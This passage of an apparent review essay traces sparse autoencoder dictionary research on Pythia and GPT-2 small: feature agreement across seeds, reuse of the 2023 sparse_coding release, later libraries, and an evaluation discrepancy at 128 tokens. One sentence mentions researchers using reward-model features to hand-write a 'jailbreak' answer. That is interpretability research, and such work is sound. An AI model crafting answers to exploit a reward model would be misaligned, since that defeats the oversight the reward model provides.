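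They also thought they were "quite close" to finding all the features in one layer of GPT-2 small. Later work on that model makes this look optimistic. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained eight dictionaries on layer 8, ranging from 768 to 98,304 features. Reconstruction error fell with each increase in size, from 2.72 to 1.14.

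### Does agreement show that a feature is real?

The 600 and 3,000 figures are both based on the assumption that a direction found by two dictionaries is probably real. Riggs Smith and Ewart were tentative about this, adding "maybe" after calling such features "realer". Researchers have since tested the idea much more thoroughly, and its weakest part has turned out to be the assumption that a feature found by only one dictionary is probably noise.

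Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders on an MLP in Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order but different random starting weights. They paired the 32,768 features in one autoencoder one to one with those in the other, and counted a pair as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 for both the encoder and decoder directions. Only 42% of features were shared, compared with 30% for a larger autoencoder on Llama 3 8B. Even with nine autoencoders, about 35% of the features in any one of them appeared in none of the others. Using MCS instead of one-to-one pairing made almost no difference.

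Many of the unshared features were easy to interpret. The description of one, for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, scored 0.865 out of 1, although the feature's similarity to its partner in the other autoencoder was only 0.10. Shared features scored higher on average, so agreement between autoencoders is still somewhat informative. The results quantify the pattern Riggs Smith described in his 2023 correction.

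The Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M dictionaries may well be more consistent than this. Paulo and Belrose mainly tested TopK autoencoders, which keep a fixed number of features active, and they found more overlap with the older method the 2023 team used, ReLU with an L1 penalty. Smaller dictionaries also agreed more, and earlier studies of ReLU autoencoders on GPT-2 had found over 90% of features shared. Tied weights should also help. *Aligned Training* (2026) attributes part of the instability to separate encoder and decoder matrices, and improves agreement by requiring each feature's encoder and decoder directions to have a dot product of 1. A tied dictionary with rows of length one always meets that condition. However, more training also increases agreement, and the 2023 paper's dictionaries trained on at most 50 million activation vectors, compared with 8 billion tokens for Paulo and Belrose's.

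Leask and colleagues found the same problem when comparing dictionaries of different sizes. In their GPT-2 dictionary of 1,536 features, 657 had no close match in the one with 768. Adding unmatched features to the smaller dictionary tended to reduce its error, whereas the Conjecture report had predicted that the surplus rows of an oversized dictionary would die. One unmatched feature responded to the phrase "make sure", and its nearest neighbours in the smaller dictionary had a similarity of only about 0.3. On text where it was active, the smaller dictionary's error rose by 0.589, about twice the rise in the larger one.

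They also showed that a feature can be interpretable without being a basic unit. They trained a second autoencoder on the feature directions of a large dictionary, and it broke a feature for Albert Einstein into parts such as scientists, famous people and German. The sparsity penalty encourages merging in every run, so two dictionaries could agree on a compound feature as easily as on a simple one. The decomposition explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so it does not show that the large dictionary's features are entirely combinations of simpler ones.

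Two features that point in nearly the same direction may not do the same thing. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026), a study of the vision model DINOv2, counts pairs with high cosine similarity separately from pairs whose removal has a matching effect on the output. The share with matching effects rose from layer 6 to layer 11, so the reliability of a match in direction may depend on the layer.

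A fair test of this on Pythia would mean training new dictionaries from different seeds, which takes under an hour of GPU time each. Comparing the nine dictionaries inside one released file would be quicker, but it could easily overstate agreement if all nine started from the same random weights. Paulo and Belrose raise this concern about a study of Google's Gemma Scope dictionaries, which all used the same seed.

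## Who reused the code and dictionaries, and the tools that followed

Other people clearly built on the 2023 release by borrowing the method from its paper, but there is no known paper or post in which outsiders say they ran the sparse_coding code or loaded Riggs Smith's Pythia dictionaries. Some people, perhaps on EleutherAI's Discord server, may have done so without writing about it. SourcePulse counts 297 GitHub stars for the repository, so many people noticed it, but starring a repository doesn't show that someone used its code.

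### Borrowing the method

The closest thing to outside reuse was *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models* (Marks, Abdullah and colleagues, 2023), which studied what language models learn when developers fine-tune them on human feedback. (The first author is Luke Marks, not the Samuel Marks who released Pythia-70M dictionaries with Aaron Mueller.) The team trained autoencoders with tied weights on the MLP activations of several small models, including Pythia-70M. They compared two dictionaries of different sizes and asked GPT-4 to describe only the features that matched best. They based their settings partly on tests by Sharkey's and Cunningham's teams, and in a post on the same project, *Early Experiments in Reward Model Interpretation*, they thanked Riggs Smith for suggestions about the architecture. But the project's repository, Apart Research's *Interpreting Reward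 Models*, has its own code for training autoencoders.

Marks and colleagues' results add a little evidence on whether tying weights helps. After one pass through the data on Pythia-70M, the reconstruction loss was 0.030 with tied weights and 0.036 with separate ones, and the tied version was also slightly sparser. Cunningham's team had found that tying sometimes hurt on MLP data. The two findings may be compatible, because Marks's team suspected that separate weights could do better with longer training.

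They also ran into a problem with automatic descriptions. They collected activations on film reviews, so GPT-4 could not distinguish a feature for criticism from a feature for criticism of films. Of the 50 best-matched features in a Pythia-70M fine-tuned to write positive film reviews, 21 had descriptions that mentioned opinions or reviews of films, compared with 13 in the original model. The increase looks like an effect of fine-tuning, but some descriptions may mention films only because the text was about films.

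Deng, Tao and Benton (2023), in *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models*, cited the Pythia paper but used neither its code nor its weights. They argued that easily described features are weak evidence that activations are sums of a few directions. To test this more directly, they used an iterative algorithm to find the feature strengths, then divided the sum of the strengths by the largest one. For a token whose features have strengths 4, 4 and 0.1, L0 counts three active features, while this measure gives 8.1/4, or about 2. On synthetic data where the number of active features was known, L0 overestimated it, and the new measure was accurate as long as the number was low. Real activations were sparser than the control data, which supports an assumption behind the Pythia paper.

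*Alternative Sparsity Methods* took methods and code from Huben's project on OthelloGPT, a model of the board game Othello, and found several penalties that worked better than the usual one. Huben was a member of the sparse_coding team, but the OthelloGPT project was separate from sparse_coding.

### The authors' own follow-up work

The clearest documented use of sparse_coding is the team's own September paper. Riggs Smith's next project, *Finding Sparse Linear Connections between Features in LLMs* (Riggs, Mitchell and Kaufman, 2023), used the same language model but different dictionaries. It appeared on 9 December, about ten weeks after he uploaded his two main sets of dictionaries. Those sets cover only the residual stream, and the new project also needed features for the MLP's output. Riggs, Mitchell and Kaufman thanked Jannik Brinkmann for training the autoencoders. Brinkmann's Hugging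 Face page, *jbrinkma/pythia-70m-saes*, has two kinds of dictionary for each of the model's six layers, but nothing there links them to this project.

The question was whether the MLP's output features could be calculated from the features going into it. Riggs and colleagues trained a matrix W to predict the output features F₂ from the input features F₁:

F₂ ≈ W F₁

They penalised large weights so that each output feature would depend on only a few inputs. One layer 1 feature came out as

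0.26 × "former" + 0.23 × "old" + 0.10 × "young"

It works roughly like a logical OR, since any of the three words can activate it. Another was 0.68 times a feature for "said" minus 0.21 times a feature for "said" shortly after a quotation. The subtraction leaves a feature for "said" with no quotation before it.

The linear prediction worked surprisingly well, given that an MLP is not a linear function. When the researchers compared it with the prediction of a small neural network, it was almost as good for 78% of features in layer 1 and for between 96% and 99.1% in layers 2 to 5. They called their cut-off for "almost as good" "sort of arbitrary" and described the work as correlational. It shows that one set of features predicts another but doesn't establish that the model computes them this way.

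Riggs Smith has also uploaded dictionaries for reward models, which score a language model's answers during fine-tuning. These dictionaries are for different models, so they don't reuse the Pythia weights either. *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* gives the background to that work. In one example, the researchers found which features affected the reward and used them to write a "jailbreak" answer by hand. By August 2024 he was working with Samuel Marks and Brinkmann on measuring progress in dictionary learning with board-game models. Their paper, written with six others, is included in chrisliu298's reading list *Awesome Sparse Autoencoders* (2024).

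### Why others started again

Anthropic's October 2023 paper gave newcomers a different recipe to copy. Huben showed that Anthropic's autoencoder was equivalent to

x̂ = Vᵀ ReLU(Mx + b) + c

The Pythia team's version uses M again in place of V and has no c, a second bias that Anthropic's autoencoder adds to every reconstruction. This bias is useful when a layer's activations cluster around a point far from zero, because Anthropic's autoencoder can store that point in c with no sparsity penalty. The tied version has to rebuild the point from features that are active on almost every token, and the penalty applies to them each time.

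Anthropic also trained on at least 160 times as much data as Cunningham and colleagues. Saving all the activations in advance, as the 2023 pipeline does, is impractical at that scale because 8 billion vectors from Pythia-70M's residual stream would take up about 8 TB.

Anthropic had not started from the Pythia project. Tristan Hume commented on Conjecture's December 2022 report that he and his colleagues at Anthropic were already working on something very similar, training autoencoders on synthetic data and small image-recognition networks. The comment's exact date is unclear, but it must predate Anthropic's October 2023 paper because he described the work as unfinished. Hume said they had not yet looked at dead neurons, but by October Anthropic's recipe included a procedure for restarting them.

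### Marks and Mueller's Pythia dictionaries

Samuel Marks and Aaron Mueller's first release, in late 2023, is the best comparison because it covered the same model, Pythia-70M-deduped. In *Some open-source dictionaries and dictionary learning infrastructure*, Marks wrote that they wanted to work on an application of dictionary learning "but lacked the dictionaries". Riggs Smith's dictionaries had been on Hugging Face since September. Marks and Mueller may not have known about them or may have needed dictionaries for the MLP. They mentioned the Cunningham team's repository only in a footnote.

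They mostly followed Anthropic's recipe, including separate matrices and restarts for dead features, and trained on about 800 million tokens. They couldn't store that many activations, so their code kept a buffer of a few thousand passages, drew random samples from it, and refilled it when it was half empty. They trained on the MLP's 512-number output, whereas Anthropic had used the MLP's hidden layer.

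The release had two sets of dictionaries. For layer 2 the results were:

| | 8,192 features | 32,768 features |
|---|---|---|
| Sparsity coefficient | 0.001 | 0.003 |
| L0 | 62 | 16 |
| Features alive | 59% | 12% |
| Loss recovered | 0.87 | 0.72 |

Loss recovered measures how well the language model works when the reconstruction replaces the real activations. It compares three values of the model's prediction loss: L with the real activations, L̂ with the reconstruction, and L₀ with the activations set to zero.

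loss recovered = (L₀ − L̂) / (L₀ − L)

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and one no better than zeros scores 0. If the loss is normally 3.0 and rises to 4.0 with zeros, a reconstruction with a loss of 3.13 scores 0.87.

The larger dictionary had fewer live features, about 3,900 compared with 4,800. Marks and Mueller thought its penalty was too strong. Its features still seemed more interpretable to them, though they found it hard to tell. The smaller dictionaries had the opposite problem in later layers, where L0 ranged from 174 to 235. In one commenter's experience with Pythia-70M, an L0 above 100 gave mostly polysemantic features.

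To test how much the most frequent features mattered, Marks removed 2,041 of them from the smaller layer 3 dictionary, which lowered L0 from 175 to just under 40. Loss recovered fell from 90% to 77.9%, slightly better than the larger dictionary's 76.5% at the same L0. He suggested that training with a weak penalty and then deleting the most frequent features might be better.

In 2024 Marks and Mueller released a better set in *dictionary_learning*, trained on 2 billion tokens, that also covered attention outputs and the residual stream. Its scores show how loss recovered can mislead. The layer 2 residual stream dictionary recovers 94% of the loss, but the missing 6% amounts to an increase of 0.55 in the loss, because the score is measured against setting the whole residual stream to zero, which does great damage. The Cunningham team's increase for layer 2 was about 0.47. The two teams may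 have used different text and measured at slightly different points in the model, so the comparison isn't a fair one. Still, there is no sign in these figures that the later dictionary, with 32,768 features and 108 active on a typical token, lost less of what the model needed.

### GPT-2 Small and the 128-token problem

Joseph Bloom's February 2024 release, *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, covered another small model that researchers often study. Each of the release's 12 dictionaries had about 25,000 features and was trained on 300 million tokens. Bloom used separate encoder and decoder matrices and a second bias, as Anthropic had. For readers looking for a project, he linked to Riggs Smith's list of research ideas.

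Bloom could now train a dictionary in three hours. A week earlier, one twice the size had taken 20 hours to train on a billion tokens. He first gave much of the credit to "ghost gradients", an extra term in the loss that pushes dead features towards the part of the activation the autoencoder misses. Then someone found a bug in his implementation. His follow-up tests showed that a correct version did reduce the number of dead features, but that using a smaller dictionary could too.

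Riggs Smith helped to settle a disagreement about how good these dictionaries were. Bloom reported that replacing GPT-2's activations with the reconstruction raised the loss from 3.3 to between 3.32 and 3.57, depending on the layer. Marks ran his own evaluation and got 6.45 for layer 1, where Bloom had 3.33, a perplexity of about 630 rather than 28. They checked whether they were using the same activations, text and bias, but none of these explained the gap.

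Riggs Smith loaded the dictionaries and found the cause. Bloom had trained and tested on passages of 128 tokens, while Marks had used longer ones, and the reconstructions became much worse after the 128th token. Marks then limited his test to 128 tokens and reproduced Bloom's results. His own Pythia dictionaries did not have this problem. The likely explanation is that GPT-2 learns a separate vector for each position in the text, so training a dictionary on short passages leaves out the vectors for later positions. Pythia handles position differently. Both sets of numbers were correct, but someone using the GPT-2 dictionaries on ordinary documents would have got results much closer to Marks's original ones.

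### The tools in 2025 and 2026

Marks and Mueller's code became dictionary_learning, a general library that supports several newer kinds of autoencoder; SourcePulse's *dictionary_learning by saprmarks* lists five. Bloom later developed SAELens, which can also download ready-made dictionaries by name. EleutherAI, which had hosted the 2023 project, started its own library, *sparsify*, in May 2024. It trains TopK autoencoders and does not support the L1 penalty that the Pythia team used, because its developers consider TopK better in every respect. It computes activations during training, so it needs no disk space for them but has to run the language model again for each new choice of settings. The 2023 code stored activations on disk and could reuse them when the settings changed.

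Neuronpedia, a website for browsing features, has pages for a set of Pythia-70M dictionaries labelled "sm". The release page, *Sparse Autoencoders for Pythia-70M-Deduped*, doesn't list who made them, but it was almost certainly Samuel Marks. The label matches his initials, and the set includes attention outputs, as his own set does. SAELens uses the same label for a set of residual stream dictionaries with 32,768 features each, the size of the dictionaries in his 2024 release.

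Researchers have reused these weights. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) loaded them to estimate how many features each part of Pythia-70M uses. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) used the "sm" residual stream set from SAELens. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) used four public releases, one from Marks and three from EleutherAI, but none from Riggs Smith. Convenience is probably part of the reason, since SAELens users need only a name to load a set, while Riggs Smith's main files are harder to load and come without instructions.

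The sparse_coding repository is no longer active. As of April 2026, SourcePulse listed its last change as "2 years ago" and found no stated licence, so others have no clear permission to copy or adapt the code. Sparsify, by contrast, has the permissive MIT licence. SourcePulse also reports that the repository now directs users to a separate library called sparse_autoencoder. This appears to be *Sparse Autoencoder*, a package with its own documentation, an installer and an Anthropic-style second bias. HuFY-dev has a copy of it.

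The main releases for these small models compare as follows:

| Release | Model | Features per dictionary | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riggs Smith, September 2023 | Pythia-70M and 410M | 3,072 and 4,096 | 5 to 50 million vectors, going by the paper |
| Marks and Mueller, late 2023 | Pythia-70M | 8,192 and 32,768 | 800 million tokens |
| Bloom, February 2024 | GPT-2 Small | about 25,000 | 300 million tokens |
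| Marks and Mueller, 2024 | Pythia-70M | 32,768 | 2 billion tokens |
| nileshsarkar-ai, 2026 | Pythia-410M | 32,768 | 300 million tokens |

The last of these, nileshsarkar-ai's *pythia-410m-saes-x32-l1-adaptive*, shows how much the usual scale has changed since Riggs Smith's set for the same model. It has R = 32 and covers all 24 layers, while his has R = 4 and covers 13. Training adjusted the sparsity penalty automatically to aim for about 150 active features per token, which removed the need to choose from a sweep of α values afterwards. A README explains the file names and gives code for loading the weights, but users still have to look in the training script for the class that runs them.
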